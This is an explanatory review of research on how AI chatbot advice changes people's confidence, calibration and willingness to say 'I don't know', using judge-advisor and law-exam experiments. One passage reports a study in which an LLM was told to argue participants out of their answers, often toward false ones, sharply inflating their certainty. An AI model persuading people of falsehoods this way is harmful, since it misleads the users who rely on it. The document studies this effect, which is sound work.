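# AI advice, false certainty and user agency: measuring what AI assistance does to human judgment

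## Advice, confidence and the two questions about AI assistance

AI advice is any answer or recommendation from an AI system that a person may use to decide what to believe or do. Much of it comes from chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs) that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report that ChatGPT has more than 700 million weekly users, according to a count they cite, and that most of these users' messages ask for information or practical guidance. Psychologists were studying how people take advice from one another long before ChatGPT. Their methods work fairly well for studying chatbots too, though the worries are partly new. One is that people come away surer than they should be, and the other is that they stop reasoning for themselves.

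Suppose an accountant has an offer from a smaller firm. The pay is ten per cent better, but the commute is longer, and the partner who wants to hire her may retire within two years. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she should accept. It replies with six well-organised paragraphs that end by recommending the job, and she takes it. People do act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked with an AI for twenty minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

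We can ask whether the accountant is now surer than the evidence warrants, and whether the decision is still the product of her own thinking. As the table shows, the answer to one question can be bad when the answer to the other is not. The two are easy to confuse because people worry most about the case where both answers are bad.

| | She reasons about the offer herself | She takes over the chatbot's answer |
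|---|---|---|
| Her confidence fits the evidence | She checks the chatbot's points against the contract, phones a former employee, and puts the chance that she will be glad of the move at 65% | She accepts because the chatbot recommends it, and says 60%, knowing that such advice often turns out wrong |
| Her confidence exceeds the evidence | She does her own sums, ignores the chatbot, and is 95% sure on the strength of one friendly interview | She accepts because the chatbot recommends it, and is 95% sure because the answer read so well |

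None of the four cases settles whether accepting is the right decision. Being in the right-hand column is not necessarily a failure. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice without understanding it belongs there, and few people would blame her. But she gives up some epistemic agency, a person's active part in forming, checking and revising their own beliefs. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which column a person is in. Koch (2026) makes the same point in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* about work done with AI help, where two people may hand in identical output but understand it to very different degrees.

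Talking to an AI doesn't always make people more certain. In a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues, which *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) re-analyses, participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, some by talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o and others by writing in a plain journaling page. Those who talked with the model ended the program less committed to their career plans. Commitment to a plan is different from confidence in an answer, but the result is evidence against any simple rule that AI makes people more certain.

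### Measuring confidence

In this research, confidence is the probability a person gives that an answer is right, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how well the two match. If the accountant is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she rates at 70% confidence are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the result is positive. A difference of zero does not guarantee good calibration, because a person can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors cancel in the average.

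Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of someone who is 90% confident in every answer she gets right and 80% confident in every answer she gets wrong, and who is right 60% of the time. Her confidence is far too high, but it perfectly distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones.

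Suppose the accountant does this on ten questions about employment law. She gets six right with 90% confidence and four wrong with 80% confidence. Her mean confidence is (6 × 90 + 4 × 80) / 10, or 86%. Her accuracy is 60%, so the overconfidence gap is 26 percentage points.

The Brier score combines both kinds of skill in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each of her right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.62, and dividing by her 10 answers gives a score of 0.262. Lower scores are better, so she does slightly worse than someone who said 50% to everything, who would score 0.25.

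In the second row below, she answers the same questions but states 60% confidence each time. In the third, she has AI advice, gets eight right, and states 95% confidence each time.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | Does confidence separate right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, 90% when right and 80% when wrong | 86% | 60% | 26 points | 0.262 | Perfectly |
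| Alone, always 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | Not at all |
| With AI advice, always 95% | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.183 | Not at all |

The numbers are invented. In the last row, with advice, she is more accurate, her gap is narrower and her Brier score is the best of the three, but she can no longer tell which two answers to check. Whether the AI has helped or harmed her judgment therefore depends on the measure.

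Breaking the Brier score into its parts shows why this happens. Fleming and Lau define it as the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration term (how far confidence at each level differs from the share of right answers at that level), minus a resolution term (how far those shares differ from the overall accuracy). The score is 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 in the first row and 0.16 + 0.0225 − 0 in the last. The last row has lower outcome variance and a smaller calibration error, but no resolution.

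To measure sensitivity by itself, researchers usually compute the area under a curve. For each confidence level, they count what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it, then plot one share against the other. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5, where confidence carries no information, to 1, where every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one. A person's general tendency to report high or low confidence does not affect the area, but their accuracy does. People look more sensitive on easy tasks than on hard ones, which is a problem for research on AI because help from an AI changes how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-*d*′, which estimates how much of the evidence behind a person's answers also informs their confidence. Dividing it by *d*′, the ordinary measure of task performance, gives the person's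 metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers does not inform the confidence ratings.

These measurements require many answers and a key to mark them against. The accountant has made only one decision, and nobody will know how the other job would have gone. Jones and colleagues list career advice among the cases where feedback comes late, and note that outcomes such as job applications depend on so much else that it is hard to attribute a failure to the adviser. This is why most of the evidence on confidence comes from quiz questions and logic puzzles, and why applying it to a job offer requires further argument.

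### Answer, see advice, answer again

The standard experiment on advice is the judge-advisor design, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees someone else's answer, and then answers again. The experimenter compares the judge's two answers to see what the advice changed.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gave 30 students fifteen questions about the dates of historical events and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. One question asked when the Suez Canal opened. In his sample screen the student's own estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. Influence is then the distance moved as a share of the distance available:

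weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A student who stays at 1905 has a weight of 0, and one who switches to 1830 has a weight of 1. A student who moves to 1885 has covered 20 of the 75 years, which gives a weight of 0.27.

That was also the average weight in the study. Twenty-eight of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average, although their advisers were fellow students who were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Yaniv interpreted this as underweighting, and the Suez question shows why. The canal opened in 1869, so one estimate is 36 years late and the other 39 years early. Their midpoint misses by less than two years, while 1885 misses by 16. Independent errors tend to cancel, so weighting both estimates equally is a good policy when neither person is known to be more accurate.

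The finding has held up in a milder form. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers described as poor, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those described as good. When they had no particular information about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. A job offer is surely closer to the subjective or uncertain kind. The true average may be somewhat lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and studies usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

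Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. This fits his finding that students who knew more discounted advice more, giving it a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that trust also matters, as people discount advice when they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice.

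The students lost little accuracy by discounting advice. Advice cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and Yaniv calculated that weighting it closer to the ideal would have gained them only another 3 to 6%. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that discounting looks like an error only because the laboratory is so safe. Being too trusting can do great harm elsewhere, and people bring that caution into the laboratory with them. This seems plausible, and it matters for AI too, since people can hardly know how much weight to give an adviser whose reliability varies from one subject to the next. The even split is also a benchmark only for a judge and adviser who are equally accurate. If the adviser is much more accurate, a weight of 0.5 is too low.

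The average weight also doesn't show how people arrive at it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% will have a mean weight of 0.3 without ever combining the advice with their own estimate. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of two colours in a display with recommendations from a machine, and simple averaging was the most common behaviour. But weight of advice still measures only influence, so a weight of 1 could come from a judge who thought hard and found the adviser right, or from one who did not think.

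Jones and colleagues adapted the design to chatbots by replacing the single number with a live conversation. Their questions had two options, so participants couldn't settle on an answer between their own and the adviser's. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an LLM and 65% when it was human. That looks quite unlike the underweighting found in earlier studies, though the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. If Yaniv is right about why people discount advice, a chatbot removes part of the cause by giving reasons along with its answer. Consistent with this, conversations with an LLM in the same series of experiments were much more persuasive than a one-line hint that only stated which option was supposedly correct. But a conversation is also longer than a hint and responds to what the person says, which may also make it more persuasive.

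On the last question of their first experiment, the experimenters told the LLM to argue against whatever the participant had answered, and they picked a question on which that participant felt unsure. Mean confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat 0 on the confidence scale as "entirely unsure", which on a two-option question means even odds. If participants read it the same way, 21% stands for about a 60% chance of being right and 76% for 88%, so they were overconfident by roughly 10 points before the conversation and 41 after it. Subtracting accuracy from the raw confidence ratings would instead make them look underconfident by 30 points at the start. The figures are no guide to ordinary use, because the LLM was instructed to persuade participants, half the time of something false.

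### Handing over a task and handing over a judgment

People have long used tools to spare themselves mental work. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone hands a defined mental task to a tool but keeps charge of the judgment. When the accountant uses a calculator to work out the yearly cost of the longer commute, she has decided that the cost matters and chosen the figures, and she knows what the result is for. She will probably notice if the answer is ten times too large.

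Asking a chatbot "Should I take this job?" is different because the answer already includes a weighing of pay against time and risk. She may still weigh them herself, but if she adopts the answer with minimal scrutiny, she has done what the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The tool alone doesn't determine which happens. She could ask the same chatbot only to compare the two pension schemes and decide the rest herself, which would be offloading, as with a calculator. The trouble is that, unlike a calculator, the chatbot can take over the whole decision if she types one more sentence.

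A search engine returns a list of documents by different authors, who often disagree, and the user has to open some, compare them and put an answer together, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, fitted to the question, on almost any subject. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) identify three ways in which generative AI differs from earlier aids such as navigation apps: it serves a wide range of tasks, its inputs and outputs are flexible, and it generates new content. They also note that people can adopt some of the advice and leave the rest, so reliance becomes a matter of degree. Search can distort users' confidence too, and they cite studies which found that looking things up online inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge.

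In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a chat with another participant, or no advice. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 64.5. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing and the chatbot itself as more rational and trustworthy, but they gave about the same amount in each condition (£25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice). This suggests that people can be impressed by advice without being swayed by it. However, the statistical evidence for no difference was only weak to moderate, and people may hold firmer views on what to give away than on a physics puzzle.

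## False certainty: does AI help make people overconfident?

The claim that AI makes people overconfident can mean several things. It may mean only that people feel surer when they use AI. It may mean that their confidence rises more than their accuracy, which is false certainty. Or it may mean that they get worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. Each needs its own measurement, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

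Average confidence is enough to show whether people feel surer. A rise is no problem by itself, since people who get more questions right with help ought to be more confident. To find false certainty, a researcher has to compare two changes:

false certainty = (confidence with AI − confidence without AI) − (accuracy with AI − accuracy without AI)

A positive result means that confidence rose more than accuracy. Averages cannot reveal a loss of sensitivity, so researchers measure sensitivity separately, using the area under the curve or meta-*d*′. In the accountant's quiz on employment law, AI advice raised her confidence by 9 points and her accuracy by 20, so there was no false certainty, even though her sensitivity fell to zero.

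All of these measures need a comparison group without AI. People overestimate their scores on hard questions even without help, so overestimation among AI users is not enough to show that AI caused it.

In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI improved performance more for people of low ability, but that among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. Presumably someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to use the AI's answer instead of her own.

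### The law-school admission studies

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, collected all of these measures. In their first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with GPT-4o open beside the question. They had to send at least one prompt per problem, and could use a button to copy the whole problem and paste it into the chat. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

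Participants got 12.98 problems right on average. The comparison group came from an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people solved the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45. GPT-4o working alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so participants did slightly worse than the model they consulted. They estimated, on average, that they had got 16.5 right, which was about three and a half too many, and nobody in the study scored above 16.

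Participants' confidence in individual answers was only a weak guide to which ones were right. It averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance.

Jansen's participants, who were in a different study, also overestimated their scores. Fernandes and colleagues estimated that the general upward bias was about twice as large in their own sample. GPT-4o may have made people more overconfident, or the two groups of people may have differed.

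Their second study had its own comparison group. Of the 452 people in the analysis, 245 used GPT-4o and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised both groups extra money for estimating their scores accurately. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two groups.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 | +3.60 |
| Participants' own estimate | 13.62 | 17.13 | +3.51 |
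| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 | −0.09 |
| Confidence in right answers | 77.6 | 86.0 | +8.4 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 73.0 | 82.6 | +9.5 |
| Area under the curve | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.01 |

People with AI were more confident, and Shaw and Nave also report higher confidence among people with access to a chatbot. But in this study accuracy rose as much as the estimates did, and sensitivity was the same in both groups, so by the definition above it found no false certainty. Participants overestimated their scores by nearly four questions with or without AI. Fernandes and colleagues note that the overestimate was slightly larger without it, although they present the second study as a replication of the first. The title of Aalto University's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is a causal claim that the second study does not support.

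The ratings of individual answers are, if anything, more favorable to AI. Weighting the confidence figures in the table by the shares of right and wrong answers gives a mean confidence of about 75% without AI, compared with 49% accuracy, and about 85% with AI, compared with 67% accuracy. The overconfidence gap is roughly 27 points without AI and 18 with it. This calculation treats the slider as a probability scale, which participants may not have done, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

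People with AI made fewer mistakes, about 7 instead of 10, but it is still worrying that they were surer of the ones they made. People are less likely to recheck a mistake they are 83% sure about than one they are 73% sure about. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much harm a mistake does and who else might catch it.

The comparison has weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to the two groups at random. They recruited 250 people for each group, then excluded 43 from the group without AI and 5 from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. The result also depends on how good the AI was. GPT-4o alone solved about 68% of these problems. If participants had worked with a model that solved 95%, and had mostly accepted its answers, the same estimate of 17 out of 20 would have been too low.

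### What happens to the Dunning-Kruger effect

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they did, while people who are good at it underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect disappeared among AI users, although one might expect AI to make it worse by giving the least able people fluent answers that they cannot check.

Testing for it is harder than it looks. If we sort people by score and compare their estimates, the lowest scorers will seem to overestimate partly because some of them were simply unlucky on the day. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model in which each person has an underlying skill θ:

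share of questions right = Φ(θ)

share the person thinks are right = Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise σ measures how poorly people's estimates follow their skill. When σ is 1, estimates follow skill closely, apart from the bias. When σ is larger, estimates bunch in the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong performers too low.

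In the first study, the researchers estimated *b* at 0.23 and the noise, σ, at 1.78 for people without AI. With those values, someone who gets 31% of the questions right overestimates their score at 44%, while someone who gets 84% right underestimates theirs at 76%, which is the Dunning-Kruger effect. For people with AI, the estimates were 0.45 and 1.01, and people with the same two scores would both overestimate, expecting 48% and 92%. In the second study, the noise was also lower with AI, at 1.13 compared with 1.53 without it.

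So the effect disappeared partly because high scorers no longer underestimated themselves, but this was not much of an improvement because they overestimated themselves instead. Low scorers were still less accurate about themselves than high scorers. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues reason that a bias shared by everyone could produce this difference on its own, since people near the top of the scale have less room to overestimate.

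It is also unclear what a score measures when GPT-4o may have done most of the work. In the first study, more than half of the participants scored exactly 14, 15 or 16, close to the model's own average. Fernandes and colleagues found that 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often by copying in the question and taking the answer. A strong and a weak reasoner who both do this will get similar scores, which reveal little about either of them. The researchers suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware. The Dunning-Kruger curve relates skill to self-assessment, and a score achieved with AI help is no longer a good measure of skill, so it is misleading to describe AI as making the curve steeper.

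Knowing about AI did not seem to protect people from overconfidence. Participants in the first study, and the AI users in the second, filled in a 31-item questionnaire on their understanding and use of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20, and did not score any higher. In Aalto University's account, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstates this finding by describing higher AI literacy as bringing more overconfidence. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and the questionnaire measured what people claimed to know. People who rate themselves generously will probably do so both when they guess their scores and when they describe their grasp of AI. A test of actual knowledge might give a different result.

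### Asking for advice and being given it

In the law-school studies, everyone in the AI group had to consult the model. Ordinary users decide when to ask, and those who ask may differ from those who don't. Colombatto and colleagues ran one study in which people could choose when to ask and another in which they had no choice.

Participants planned four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment open day, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The advice was a fixed text written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step, such as arranging transport for the camping trip. They scored each plan by how many steps from a reference answer it contained. By calibration, the researchers mean whether more confident people wrote better plans. The ratings can show this, but they cannot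 show overconfidence, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular level of accuracy.

In the first study, 200 people could ask for the AI's advice, and did so on 81% of events. Those who asked tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Their plans included 55% of the steps, compared with 27% for plans made without the advice. But the more confident they were in themselves, the less complete their plans were. Among people who declined the advice, greater self-confidence went with more complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues concluded that the people who declined had some insight into their own performance, and that having the AI's output disrupted this insight.

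The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and among people who declined, the link between confidence and completeness could easily have been zero. The pattern among those who asked also has another possible explanation. In the study, people with low self-confidence stayed closer to the AI's text. That text was long and detailed, so copying it produced a complete plan, while a confident person who wrote her own version would include fewer steps. Low confidence could then go with high completeness even if nobody's self-knowledge got worse.

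In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 146 of the 300 participants to receive advice on two of the four events. This time, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and the researchers found no evidence that the advice weakened this link. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so any harm from merely seeing the advice should have shown up as a difference between them. The lack of such a difference suggests that the poorer calibration in the first study came from the kind of people who asked for advice, or from what they did with it after asking.

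This result does not show that AI advice is harmless to calibration, because the second study tested lighter use of the advice. Among participants who chose the advice, 53% of plans were near copies of the AI's text, compared with 25% among those assigned to receive it. In daily life people usually choose to ask, so if heavy copying damages calibration, an experiment that gives advice to people who did not choose it will understate the damage. To settle this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to copy or not to copy, which neither study did.

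Colombatto and colleagues also conclude from the second study that exposure to advice raises people's confidence in themselves, but it did not do so on average. People with and without advice ended up equally confident in their own planning, after adjustment for their initial confidence (*p* = 0.999). Initial and final confidence were less closely linked among people with advice. Those who started out unsure ended up a little surer than their counterparts without advice, and those who started out sure ended up a little less sure. Average confidence in the AI did rise.

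The missing steps were a better sign that something had gone wrong. The researchers had removed some steps from the AI's advice, and people who received it included 18% of those steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. The advice made plans more complete overall, but it also made people more likely to leave out the steps it left out. Their confidence in the AI did not predict whether they would notice the omissions.

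Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, looked at how much of the work people hand over. Their participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and for judgment. Those who worked unaided were the best calibrated. People who handed over the judgment became overconfident, but people who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident. (They call all of this offloading, including the handing over of judgment itself.)

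More AI help did not produce more overconfidence, so the help did not simply make people surer. People who did the remembering themselves may have felt that they had worked on the case and taken some credit for the verdict, while people who did neither task may have had little reason to feel sure of it. Help with both tasks may also have improved decisions without participants noticing, in which case they would count as underconfident even though their confidence had not fallen. The two explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart would require separate figures for confidence and accuracy in each condition.

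### Where the extra confidence might come from

One possible explanation is fluency. When an idea is easy to understand or comes quickly to mind, people tend to take that ease as a sign that they know it or that it is true. A chatbot's answer is usually clear and well organised even when it is wrong, so ease of reading is a poor guide to accuracy. Colombatto and colleagues cite a related finding by Stone and Storm that people used the speed of an internet search to judge how well they would later remember the information. But neither Colombatto and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues compared fluent advice with clumsy advice of the same quality, so fluency is a plausible explanation that their experiments did not test.

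Another possible explanation is that people mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. This idea comes from research on search engines, above all *Searching for Explanations* by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015). According to Colombatto and colleagues' summary of the experiments, people who had searched the internet then rated their own knowledge more highly. Dunn and colleagues (2021) linked looking things up online to inflated confidence and poorer metacognitive sensitivity. Hints can have a similar effect. Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) argue that people who succeed with outside help may credit their own competence.

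A chatbot could make users more or less likely to mistake its work for their own. Users don't have to combine several sources themselves, so they have less work to take credit for, and the answer is clearly labeled as coming from the chatbot. On the other hand, they chose the question and perhaps edited the reply, and by the next day they may not remember which of the arguments were theirs. The planning studies contain some evidence that people do credit the AI, since those who received advice became more confident in the AI.

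People may also be overconfident before they start using the AI. In the first law-school study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants beforehand how many of the 20 problems they expected to solve with the AI. The average answer was 15.96, three more than they went on to solve. Using GPT-4o for the task raised the estimate by only about half a question. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of a sham AI, so believing they have help may be enough to make people overconfident.

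Expectation explains the law-school results better than fluency or borrowed knowledge does, at least for the overall estimate, but it doesn't explain why participants failed to revise that estimate as they went along. They received no marks, and according to Aalto University, most rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The logs show an average of about 2.4 prompts per question, so a minority must have sent many more. People who paste in a question and accept the first reply have few chances to see the model contradict itself or make a mistake.

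### Rating the joint answer

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems they thought they had solved "using the AI". A participant who answers 17 is estimating what she and GPT-4o achieved together, and she may still judge accurately what she could have done alone. If so, AI did not make her overestimate herself.

The objection is sound as far as people's opinion of their own ability goes, and the study's own data support it. Participants also estimated how many problems they would solve without AI, and their average answer was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it. That is about two more than people without AI actually solved, but the estimate did not rise after participants worked with GPT-4o. If they had been mistaking the model's answers for their own knowledge, we would expect it to have risen.

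But participants still overestimated their joint score with GPT-4o, putting it at 16.5 problems when it was 13. This seems to be because they thought too highly of the model. Afterwards they guessed, on average, that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, when it averaged 13.65. A few wild guesses may have raised that average, but the top-scoring group, whose guesses varied little, put the figure at 18. People who misjudge an adviser need to learn more about the adviser, since learning to be modest about their own reasoning won't help much.

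The objection also doesn't apply to the confidence ratings for individual answers. Participants rated how likely their response was to be correct, which doesn't depend on who worked it out. If the accountant is 95% sure that she should take the job because a chatbot recommended it, but the recommendation justifies only 60% confidence, she is overconfident even if she gives the chatbot all the credit.

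People's opinion of their own ability matters when they have to do the next task alone. In Colombatto and colleagues' second study, all participants planned the last event without advice. Those who had received advice on the previous two events were no more confident before planning it than those who had not. Two events may be too few to change people's opinion of their own ability, and the events were also quite different from one another.

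Ballotti's doctoral thesis, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), tested this more directly. After watching a statistics lecture, students solved practice problems with AI help throughout, with AI help only after a delay, or with no AI help, assigned at random. Before the test, they predicted how well they would do without outside help. Students who had constant help predicted significantly lower scores than those who had practised alone, while delayed help made no significant difference. If people mistake an AI's knowledge for their own, the students with constant help should have predicted the highest scores. Ballotti therefore did not find the overconfidence that earlier studies of outside help had reported.

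Perhaps needing help on every problem reminded the students how little they could do without it. Hearing about a test without AI may also have made them compare their own knowledge with the AI's, which someone finishing a task at work has no particular reason to do. Their lower predictions may still have been too high, because practising with AI also harmed their performance on the test. A student who lowers her prediction by five marks but scores ten marks lower is more overconfident than before.

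## Withholding judgment: when people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in the law-school studies had to answer every question, but outside an experiment people can usually decline. If a colleague asks the accountant whether his contract lets him work for a competitor, she can say she doesn't know, which may be more useful to him than a guess. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called suspension of judgment.

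Suspending judgment is different from having low confidence, which is a rating of a particular answer. Whether people suspend judgment also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A contestant in a pub quiz who gives an answer a 20% chance of being right will write it down anyway, because there is no penalty for a wrong answer. A witness who is 80% sure that she recognises a man may still tell the court that she can't identify him, because a mistake could send him to prison.

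### When it pays to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe the decision in three steps. A person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a criterion. The criterion depends on the payoffs. If a right answer earns *G*, a wrong one loses *L* and silence earns nothing, then an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

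*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Answering has a positive expected value when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a right answer and *L* is the loss from a wrong one. If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* must be above 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

To see whether people behave this way, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then retook the test with the option to skip questions. A right answer now earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel for some students and ten for others. For each student, the researchers found the confidence cut-off that best separated the questions answered from those skipped. These cut-offs fitted 92% of the decisions.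 The average cut-off was 61% when a wrong answer cost one shekel and 84% when it cost ten, so the students were a little too cautious in the first case and not quite cautious enough in the second.

Skipping questions made the students' answers more reliable. Among students who had to recall the answers without a list of options, 76% of the answers they gave were right at equal stakes, up from 47%. But they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly, down from 47%.

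Skipping questions helps only if people skip the ones they would get wrong, which takes metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose a right answer in the accountant's employment law quiz earns one point and a wrong one loses five, so answering raises her expected score only if she is more than 83% likely to be right. Alone, she answers the six questions she rated at 90%, gets them all right, skips the four she rated at 80%, which she would have got wrong, and scores 6. With AI advice she gets eight right, but she is 95% confident in all ten answers, so she can't tell which two to skip. She answers every question and scores 8 − 10 = −2.

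Koriat and Goldsmith produced a similar failure without any adviser. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with "deceptive" ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently give as Sydney. Average confidence was almost the same for both kinds (31% and 32%), but the students got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. When they could skip questions, the confidence they required before answering was also about the same, at 68% for ordinary questions and 63% for deceptive ones. Of the answers they chose to give, 75% were right on the ordinary questions and 21% on the deceptive ones, because their confidence on the deceptive questions was misleading.

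### Film questions and an adviser that was nearly always wrong

A chatbot can give people misleading confidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The questions included what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* and what color the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. If the advice had been good, people might have declined less often simply because they were sensibly using a reliable tool.

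In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies showed one of three stored replies from Study 1a, chosen at random. Studies 2 to 4 added stakes for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 also asked for a confidence rating after every question. Study 3 dropped the ratings and reminded people of the stakes each time. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

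| | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b, stored replies on request | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, unsolicited advice, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, unsolicited advice, stakes | 39% | 7% |

The drop is large in every row, and because participants were randomly assigned, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it. Unsolicited advice had about the same effect as requested advice, perhaps because people who had the choice nearly always asked. In Studies 2 and 3, participants without stakes requested advice on more than five of the six questions.

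Without AI, the rate of withholding varied from 17% to 44% on the same six questions, so it seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the task. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence ratings in Study 2 encouraged guessing. The rate also depends on their scoring, which counted blanks and random typing as withholding, along with "I don't know", but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. Some people who left a blank may have judged that they didn't know, while others may not have bothered to think about the question for a base payment of £0.30. Only the first kind of blank is suspension of judgment, but an AI that supplies something to copy would reduce both.

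Marcoccia and colleagues predicted in their preregistrations for Studies 2 to 4 that stakes would make people withhold judgment more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies showed the predicted weakening. In Study 2, stakes had no clear effect on withholding with or without AI. In Study 3, stakes raised withholding by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference well within chance. The researchers conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In relative terms, stakes in Study 3 multiplied withholding by more than four among people with AI and by only 1.3 among people without it. By either measure, people with AI could still become more cautious when mistakes cost them money.

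### What the answers were worth

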